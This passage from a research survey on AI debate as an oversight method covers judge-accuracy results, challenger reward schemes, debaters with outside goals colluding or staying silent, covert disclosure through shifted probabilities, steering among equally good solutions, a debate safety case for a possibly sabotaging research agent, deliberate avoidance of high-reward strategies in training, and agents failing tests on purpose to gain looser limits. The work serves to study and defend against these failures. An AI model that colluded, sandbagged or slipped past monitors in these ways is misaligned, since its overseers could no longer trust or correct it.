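where P is the share of accepted solutions that are right and R is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. The macro-F1 averages this with the same score for wrong solutions. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because it never catches an error.

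| Task | Players and judge | Solution only | Solution with explanations | Solution with one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
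| Mathematics | Qwen 35B, 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen 122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen 35B, 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because full debate beat a solution with explanations. In mathematics, however, the explanations made the judge worse because it agreed too easily. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the bare solution as with a debate, so debate beat the bare solution in only four pairings. Where debate helped, the judge mostly became better at rejecting wrong solutions, without rejecting more right ones.

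The researchers identify two conditions for success. The challenger must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the challenger's claims. The unsuccessful judges tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it, or made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. In the first version of the study, when the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a challenger, but in only 16–31% with one. Neither condition was met in that version's unsuccessful pairings, so the results don't show which matters more.

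Even successful judges relied heavily on the challenger. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the challenger was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. This is partly because challengers make more mistakes on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the opinion of a better-informed challenger. That is a weak basis for training, because a challenger rewarded for winning has less reason to give its honest opinion.

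### Rewarding the challenger for agreeing

Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, objected in the comments that a challenger who may freely agree isn't an opponent. He argued that the experiment tested a more elaborate way of grading, but that supervising advanced systems depends on how debate works between adversaries.

Elasky and colleagues replied that they want to train models on both a zero-sum reward and a mixed one. Under the mixed reward, the players compete only when they disagree. If they agree, neither earns anything, except that both lose if they are wrong. Suppose that the judge's verdict decides who is wrong and that every gain or loss is 1 point:

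| Challenger's choice | Judge accepts the solution | Judge rejects the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Proposer +1, challenger −1 | Proposer −1, challenger +1 |
| Agree | Both 0 | Both −1 |

If an objection succeeds with probability f, it earns the challenger 2f − 1 on average. If the judge would reject the solution with probability b even when the challenger agrees, agreeing earns −b. Objecting is therefore better when

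f > (1 − b)/2

When a solution is right and the judge would otherwise accept it, b is 0, and a false objection is worth making only if it succeeds more than half the time. Under the vote-share payoff, it was worth making if it had any chance of swaying a vote. The mixed reward would therefore discourage false objections that are unlikely to succeed, but not the harsh objections in Wells and colleagues' longer game, which usually succeeded.

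It can also discourage a challenger with a valid point from objecting. If the judge would accept a wrong solution 80% of the time without an objection, b is 0.2, and the challenger should object only if it has more than a 40% chance of convincing the judge. When both players endorse a wrong solution and the judge accepts it, they earn 0, the same as for a right one. Elasky and colleagues report no training with either reward.

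### Why the results differ

The experiments put very different amounts of pressure on the judge.

| Experiment | What a player could earn | Pressure on the players | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Judge's confidence in an assigned answer | Training | Neither player |
| Wells and colleagues | A verdict for or against the solution | Training | Challenger |
| Kenton and colleagues | A share of eight votes | Training | Challenger, or proposer after a rebuttal |
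| Arcadia Alignment | Judge's probability for or against the solution | Selection from up to 20 outputs | Challenger, or proposer after a rebuttal |
| Elasky and colleagues | Nothing | None | Neither player |

Wells and colleagues trained a challenger on mathematics, as did Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, but only the first team's judge had deteriorated badly by the end. The clearest difference is that DeepMind limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, its challengers also overwhelmed the judge. DeepMind also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two players' training stable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this is why that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. If so, some of that team's gain in accuracy may have come from the model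 learning to reason within the limit.

The value of a rebuttal seems to depend on whether the challenger attacks correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their challenger could agree with a correct solution, which left little to rebut. Arcadia Alignment did not let its challenger concede, and rebuttals helped on two of the three tasks. In DeepMind's training, rebuttals helped the weakened judge, which readily accepted false objections, but not the standard judge, which mostly rejected them.

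A judge can be too weak to benefit from debate or too strong to need it. Elasky and colleagues' smallest judges couldn't check the arguments, while the strong judge in Wells and colleagues' project could gain almost nothing from them at the start. People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges became more accurate with debate but not with a single adviser, when their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. When copies of the same AI model discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. Adding more copies of a weak judge is therefore unlikely to correct its errors.

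The results conflict most directly over whether the challenger needs training. Arcadia Alignment found an ordinary prompted challenger sufficient on most problems, while DeepMind's preliminary runs with a frozen challenger did no better than the judge alone. The proposers may explain the difference, since one that chooses among 20 solutions has far fewer chances to find what a fixed challenger overlooks than one trained over a long run. Testing this would require training the same proposer against a trained challenger and a frozen one, with the same judge and the same limit on critiques.

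All five experiments used free-form arguments, without the formal rules about subclaims that the theoretical guarantees depend on. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that approach. Structured games would need players that can follow rules, which Guan and Hou's small models could not do reliably.

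## Debaters with goals outside the game

A developer chooses the rewards in a debate but doesn't control all of the debaters' goals. For example, earlier training may have given a model the goal of making a certain research project fail, and the judge's verdict doesn't measure that. DeepMind's rewards overrode instructions to mislead, but a goal that a model already has may be harder to override.

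### How large the payoff difference must be

Suppose honest play earns a player H on average and dishonest play earns D. If dishonesty also brings an outside benefit b, in the same units, the player prefers honesty only if

H − D > b

Often the player gets the benefit only when the lie succeeds. In a contest that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, let h be the chance that the judge accepts an honest answer and f the chance that it accepts a false one. Honesty earns h and lying earns f(1 + b), so honesty is better if

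h − f > f · b, or b < h/f − 1

| Game | Honest answer accepted | False answer accepted | Benefit needed to make lying pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 3 |
| Doubly-efficient debate, guaranteed minimum | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Random checks, ρ = 4, three splits, one run | 100% | 98.4% | 0.016 |
| The same checks, 293 runs | 100% | 1% | About 100 |
| Obfuscated argument, challenger has to guess | 100% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

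A payoff difference that is large enough for a player who only wants to win can be far too small for one with another goal.

The developer could multiply every payoff in the game by Λ, which makes honesty the better choice when Λ > b/(H − D). Bergemann and colleagues prove a similar result for several agents whose preferences the designer doesn't know. Each agent reports its type, which covers what it wants, can do and believes. The designer scores the report by how well the beliefs of that type predict the other agents' reports. If a false report lowers the expected score by at least δ and brings a private benefit of at most M, then multiplying the score by any Λ of at least M/δ makes honesty at least as good as lying.

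In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, an agent of the first type thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent shares its type, while an agent of the second type is certain that the other is of the first type. A false report lowers either agent's expected score by 2/9, so the score would have to be multiplied by a Λ of 4.5 to offset a private benefit of 1. The designer must know what each type believes, and no two types may have the same beliefs. Honest reporting is also only one equilibrium, and Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work.

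Larger rewards may not affect training. In Rad and colleagues' equation, learning depends on reward differences relative to the spread of the rewards, and multiplying every reward by ten leaves that ratio unchanged.

However, training does not take b into account, so an outside goal is most likely to survive if the moves that serve it earn as much reward as any others, or if the model never tries the moves that would earn more.

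### How players in a zero-sum game can both gain

In the blog post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík warns about rule changes that leave the players' payoffs not fully opposed. But a shared goal outside the game gives the players a common interest even if the rules stay the same. For example, the winner might get 1 and the loser −1, while both also gain b if the judge accepts a certain lie.

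| Challenger's choice | Proposer | Challenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes the lie | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Stays silent | 1 + b | −1 + b | 2b |

The judge's rewards still add up to zero, but the players' combined payoff is 2b higher if the challenger stays silent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantees for the game in the first row, where the players care only about the judge's rewards.

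In a single debate, the challenger gives up 2 points to gain b, so it stays silent only if b is greater than 2. A series of debates lowers that threshold. Suppose the players swap roles at random, another debate follows with probability c, and exposing a lie makes both play honestly from then on. Honest play averages 0 over the two roles, so a challenger that exposes the lie earns 1 in total. If it stays silent, it expects b/(1 − c) − 1. Silence is then better if

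b > 2(1 − c)

At c = 0.99, a benefit of 0.02 is enough. This requires players that look beyond the current debate, so Demski wanted training to reward each move only for its immediate payoff.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that even a slight outside preference can decide the result. The debaters know the right answer to a question with two possible answers. They answer in turn and argue if they disagree. A person then chooses an answer, and the debaters who gave it split a prize of 1. Each debater also gets ε if the person ends up with the right answer, so a debater with a negative ε prefers the person to be wrong. The table shows the payoffs for two debaters with ε = −0.1 when the truth is slightly easier to support.

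| First debater | Second debater | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| True | False | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| False | True | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| False | False | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Competition can make debaters honest even when both want the judge to be wrong. They would prefer to lie together, but the second debater gets a higher payoff by contradicting a lie than by supporting it. The first debater foresees this, so both tell the truth.

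Three such debaters all lie. The answer backed by more debaters wins, so if the first two disagree, the third decides. It gets half the prize either way, so its slight preference for an error makes it choose the lie. The others expect this and lie too. The pattern reverses if ε is positive and the truth is slightly harder to support. Then an odd number of debaters works and an even number fails. A developer who doesn't know the debaters' preferences can't tell which number to use. The result also depends on debaters reasoning perfectly about everyone who answers after them.

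*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests adapting methods that people use against cartels, including penalties, rewards for reporting collusion, and rotating participants. In the repeated debate above, a bonus B for exposing a lie would raise the threshold to (2 + B)(1 − c). With B = 8 and c = 0.99, the benefit would have to exceed 0.1 instead of 0.02. But with the bonus, the judge's payments no longer add up to zero, so players could stage lies and share the bonus, much as Truebit's proposers could profit by challenging their own errors. Rotation lowers c, but it does little if the next opponent is a copy with the same goal. The paper also warns that monitoring is expensive and that AI agents may adapt faster than the rules.

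### Correct verdicts that serve another purpose

A player doesn't need to lie or collude if several honest arguments would win equally well. Holland and colleagues describe a player that maximises

Φ + λΨ

where Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ is some other effect of the debate, and λ is how much the player values that effect. In their main case, Ψ is the amount of information that the transcript gives the judge about a fact outside the question. For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe might choose true evidence that also suggests that the owner neglected its maintenance.

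Correct answers can reveal such facts even when no one intends them to. Holland and colleagues give an abstract search problem, retold here as a software example. A program has two modules and 40 bugs, 30 of them in one module, and a reviewer has to report any one bug. If the reviewer picks at random, the bug comes from the worse module 75% of the time. Every report is correct, yet each gives a clue about which module is worse. A reviewer with a preference can make that clue stronger or weaker while still reporting a real bug.

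The rules of doubly-efficient debate tolerate small errors in the probabilities that the proposer states, so a proposer can shift each probability up or down by an amount Δ, depending on the hidden fact. As long as Δ is below about 1/(2400K), where K measures the answer's sensitivity to human judgement, the shift barely affects who wins. The proposer's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself gives the claimed answer.

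The information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it approaches all the information about the hidden fact. At K = 1 and the largest safe shift, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. This is only a rough scale, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality. A debater has much more choice in making an ordinary argument than in picking a number within a narrow tolerance, so disclosure through arguments might take far fewer steps, but Holland and colleagues did not test language models.

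Rewarding more accurate probabilities may not solve the problem, since the value of disclosure may exceed the lost reward. Under the Brier score, shifting a probability by Δ lowers the expected reward by Δ² per step, or Δ²T over T steps, and the amount disclosed grows in proportion to this penalty. A smaller shift therefore reduces both the penalty and the benefit, so a player who values disclosure highly enough can profit from a shift of any size.

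The remedy lets the challenger object when the proposer's probabilities lean the same way over many rounds. A window of 256 rounds is enough to detect the largest safe shift. An honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a proposer that shifts its probabilities by that much wins at most one debate in 150. But the judge has to audit the whole window, and the guarantee covers only this way of disclosing information, so it doesn't make the transcript confidential.

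*Unexploitable search*, a blog post about the UK AI Security Institute's research, considers an assistant that gives sound advice on experiments but consistently steers it towards its own goal. If ten solutions are equally good and one serves that goal, the assistant can choose that one every time. If it had to choose at random, three such choices in a row would have only a 0.1% chance. The post proposes a zero-sum game to encourage this randomness:

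1. The challenger secretly chooses a test for harmful outputs.
2. The proposer produces an output and wins if the test doesn't flag it.
3. If the test flags it, the challenger wins only by producing an output of similar quality that the test accepts.

A proposer that always favours the same kind of output is easy to beat, so it has to vary its choices. The post argues that at least half of the outputs will be good in equilibrium if every bad output has a good alternative of similar quality. A commenter objected that the challenger could choose tests that flag good behaviour, which would reward a well-behaved proposer for being harmful half the time. The reply was that most tests would concern features unrelated to safety, and that the main aim is to stop harmful choices from adding up across tasks. The commenter preferred to penalise outputs that differ from what a careful person would write.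 That would require many human examples and might limit the system to human ability. The game could also fail if both players share a harmful goal and avoid trying certain strategies.

### From winning debates to honest use

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI research agent that might sabotage its work with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and starts afresh. In this sketch, honesty means giving correct answers.

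| Claim | Main assumptions | Does it concern payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to the best play for both players | Such players exist at a feasible cost, training can find them, and neither avoids strategies that would earn more | Yes |
| Players at that point nearly always answer correctly | Obfuscated arguments don't win, true arguments are stable, and judges make few systematic errors | Partly |
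| The error rate stays low in use | Developers continue training on the same debate reward | Yes |
| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The agent has limited powers and can't coordinate between runs | No |

The second claim also fails if the rules reward misleading arguments. In prover-estimator debate, for example, a proposer might use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. A judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice.

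Buhl and colleagues call it a major gap that nothing guarantees a model will explore during training. A model could deliberately avoid a high-payoff strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. If it tries an honest rebuttal once in 1,000 attempts on average, a set of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of including that rebuttal, however high its reward. The developer would then see rewards level off and might wrongly conclude that training had reached equilibrium.

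If the reward is mostly reliable, the developer only has to show that the model isn't passing up much payoff, whatever the model wants. Showing this would also be evidence against collusion, because a challenger that ignores a flaw gives up points it could win. One proposed test freezes the proposer and keeps training the challenger to see whether the proposer's payoff falls sharply. If the challenger still holds back during this training, the payoff won't fall sharply and the test will miss the problem. Other proposals are to predict the gains from further exploration, or to estimate them from the best of many attempts by a trusted model. Nobody yet knows how to get a firm guarantee.

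Even a firm guarantee would not stop the player that Holland and colleagues describe, because that player gives up no payoff. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about whether a paper contains false claims might miss true but misleading statements. Also debating each of the agent's actions would help somewhat.

Buhl and colleagues' fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose effective sabotage takes ten bad actions, a run has 200 actions, and the error rate is 1%. The average run then has two errors, but 100 runs have 200, enough to fill an entire run if an agent could concentrate them there. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre between runs to prevent agents from coordinating across them, though they note that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. They conclude that the argument as a whole isn't strong with current techniques.

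### Rewards for agents with unknown aims and abilities

An agent may also withhold effort in a test because of how the developer will use the score. Bergemann and colleagues model a developer who limits an agent's actions according to its tested ability. For example, an AI purchasing agent might know the right price for an order, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, but want to spend more. The developer caps the agent's spending based on the largest order it proves it can handle.

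| Kind of agent | Can handle | Wants to overspend by | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | $800 | $100 | $800 |
| More able | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |

The more able agent gets a higher cap by failing part of the test. If the two kinds are equally common, the developer does best by giving both a cap of about $710, which makes the test useless. If more able agents instead overspent less, the ideal cap would rise with the score. The more able agent would have no reason to fail on purpose and the less able one couldn't fake a higher score, so the developer would do as well as if it knew both agents' preferences.

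Competition can help when the developer knows how two agents' preferences are related. Suppose one wants to spend too much and the other too little by the same unknown amount. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that depend on the difference between the agents' choices. This difference reveals the agents' preferences, and the rewards cancel them almost entirely. At one setting, agents who would otherwise miss the right price by $200 in opposite directions miss it by only $20. Penalising disagreement alone wouldn't achieve this, since both agents could choose the same wrong price.

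A judge can have outside goals too. In another of their models, a monitor can see how much an agent wants to overspend, but would itself like to overspend by $100. If the monitor can set the agent's rewards freely, it makes every purchase $100 too expensive, which gives an average squared error of 0.01 when amounts are measured in thousands of dollars. Suppose the agent wants to overspend by $300 in 5% of cases and is otherwise reliable. A monitor that can only approve or reject the agent's involvement would approve it every time, and the average squared error would be 0.0045. If the agent wants to overspend by $300 in half of all cases, that error rises to 0.045, and letting the monitor set the rewards is better.

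Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards from which even a biased monitor will choose the one that corrects the agent exactly. If the monitor misreports the agent's preference, the agent sometimes takes an extreme action that the monitor likes even less. The developer only needs to know how large the monitor's bias could be. But the monitor must diagnose the agent perfectly, because an honest mistake of $50 would trigger the extreme action in 5% of cases.
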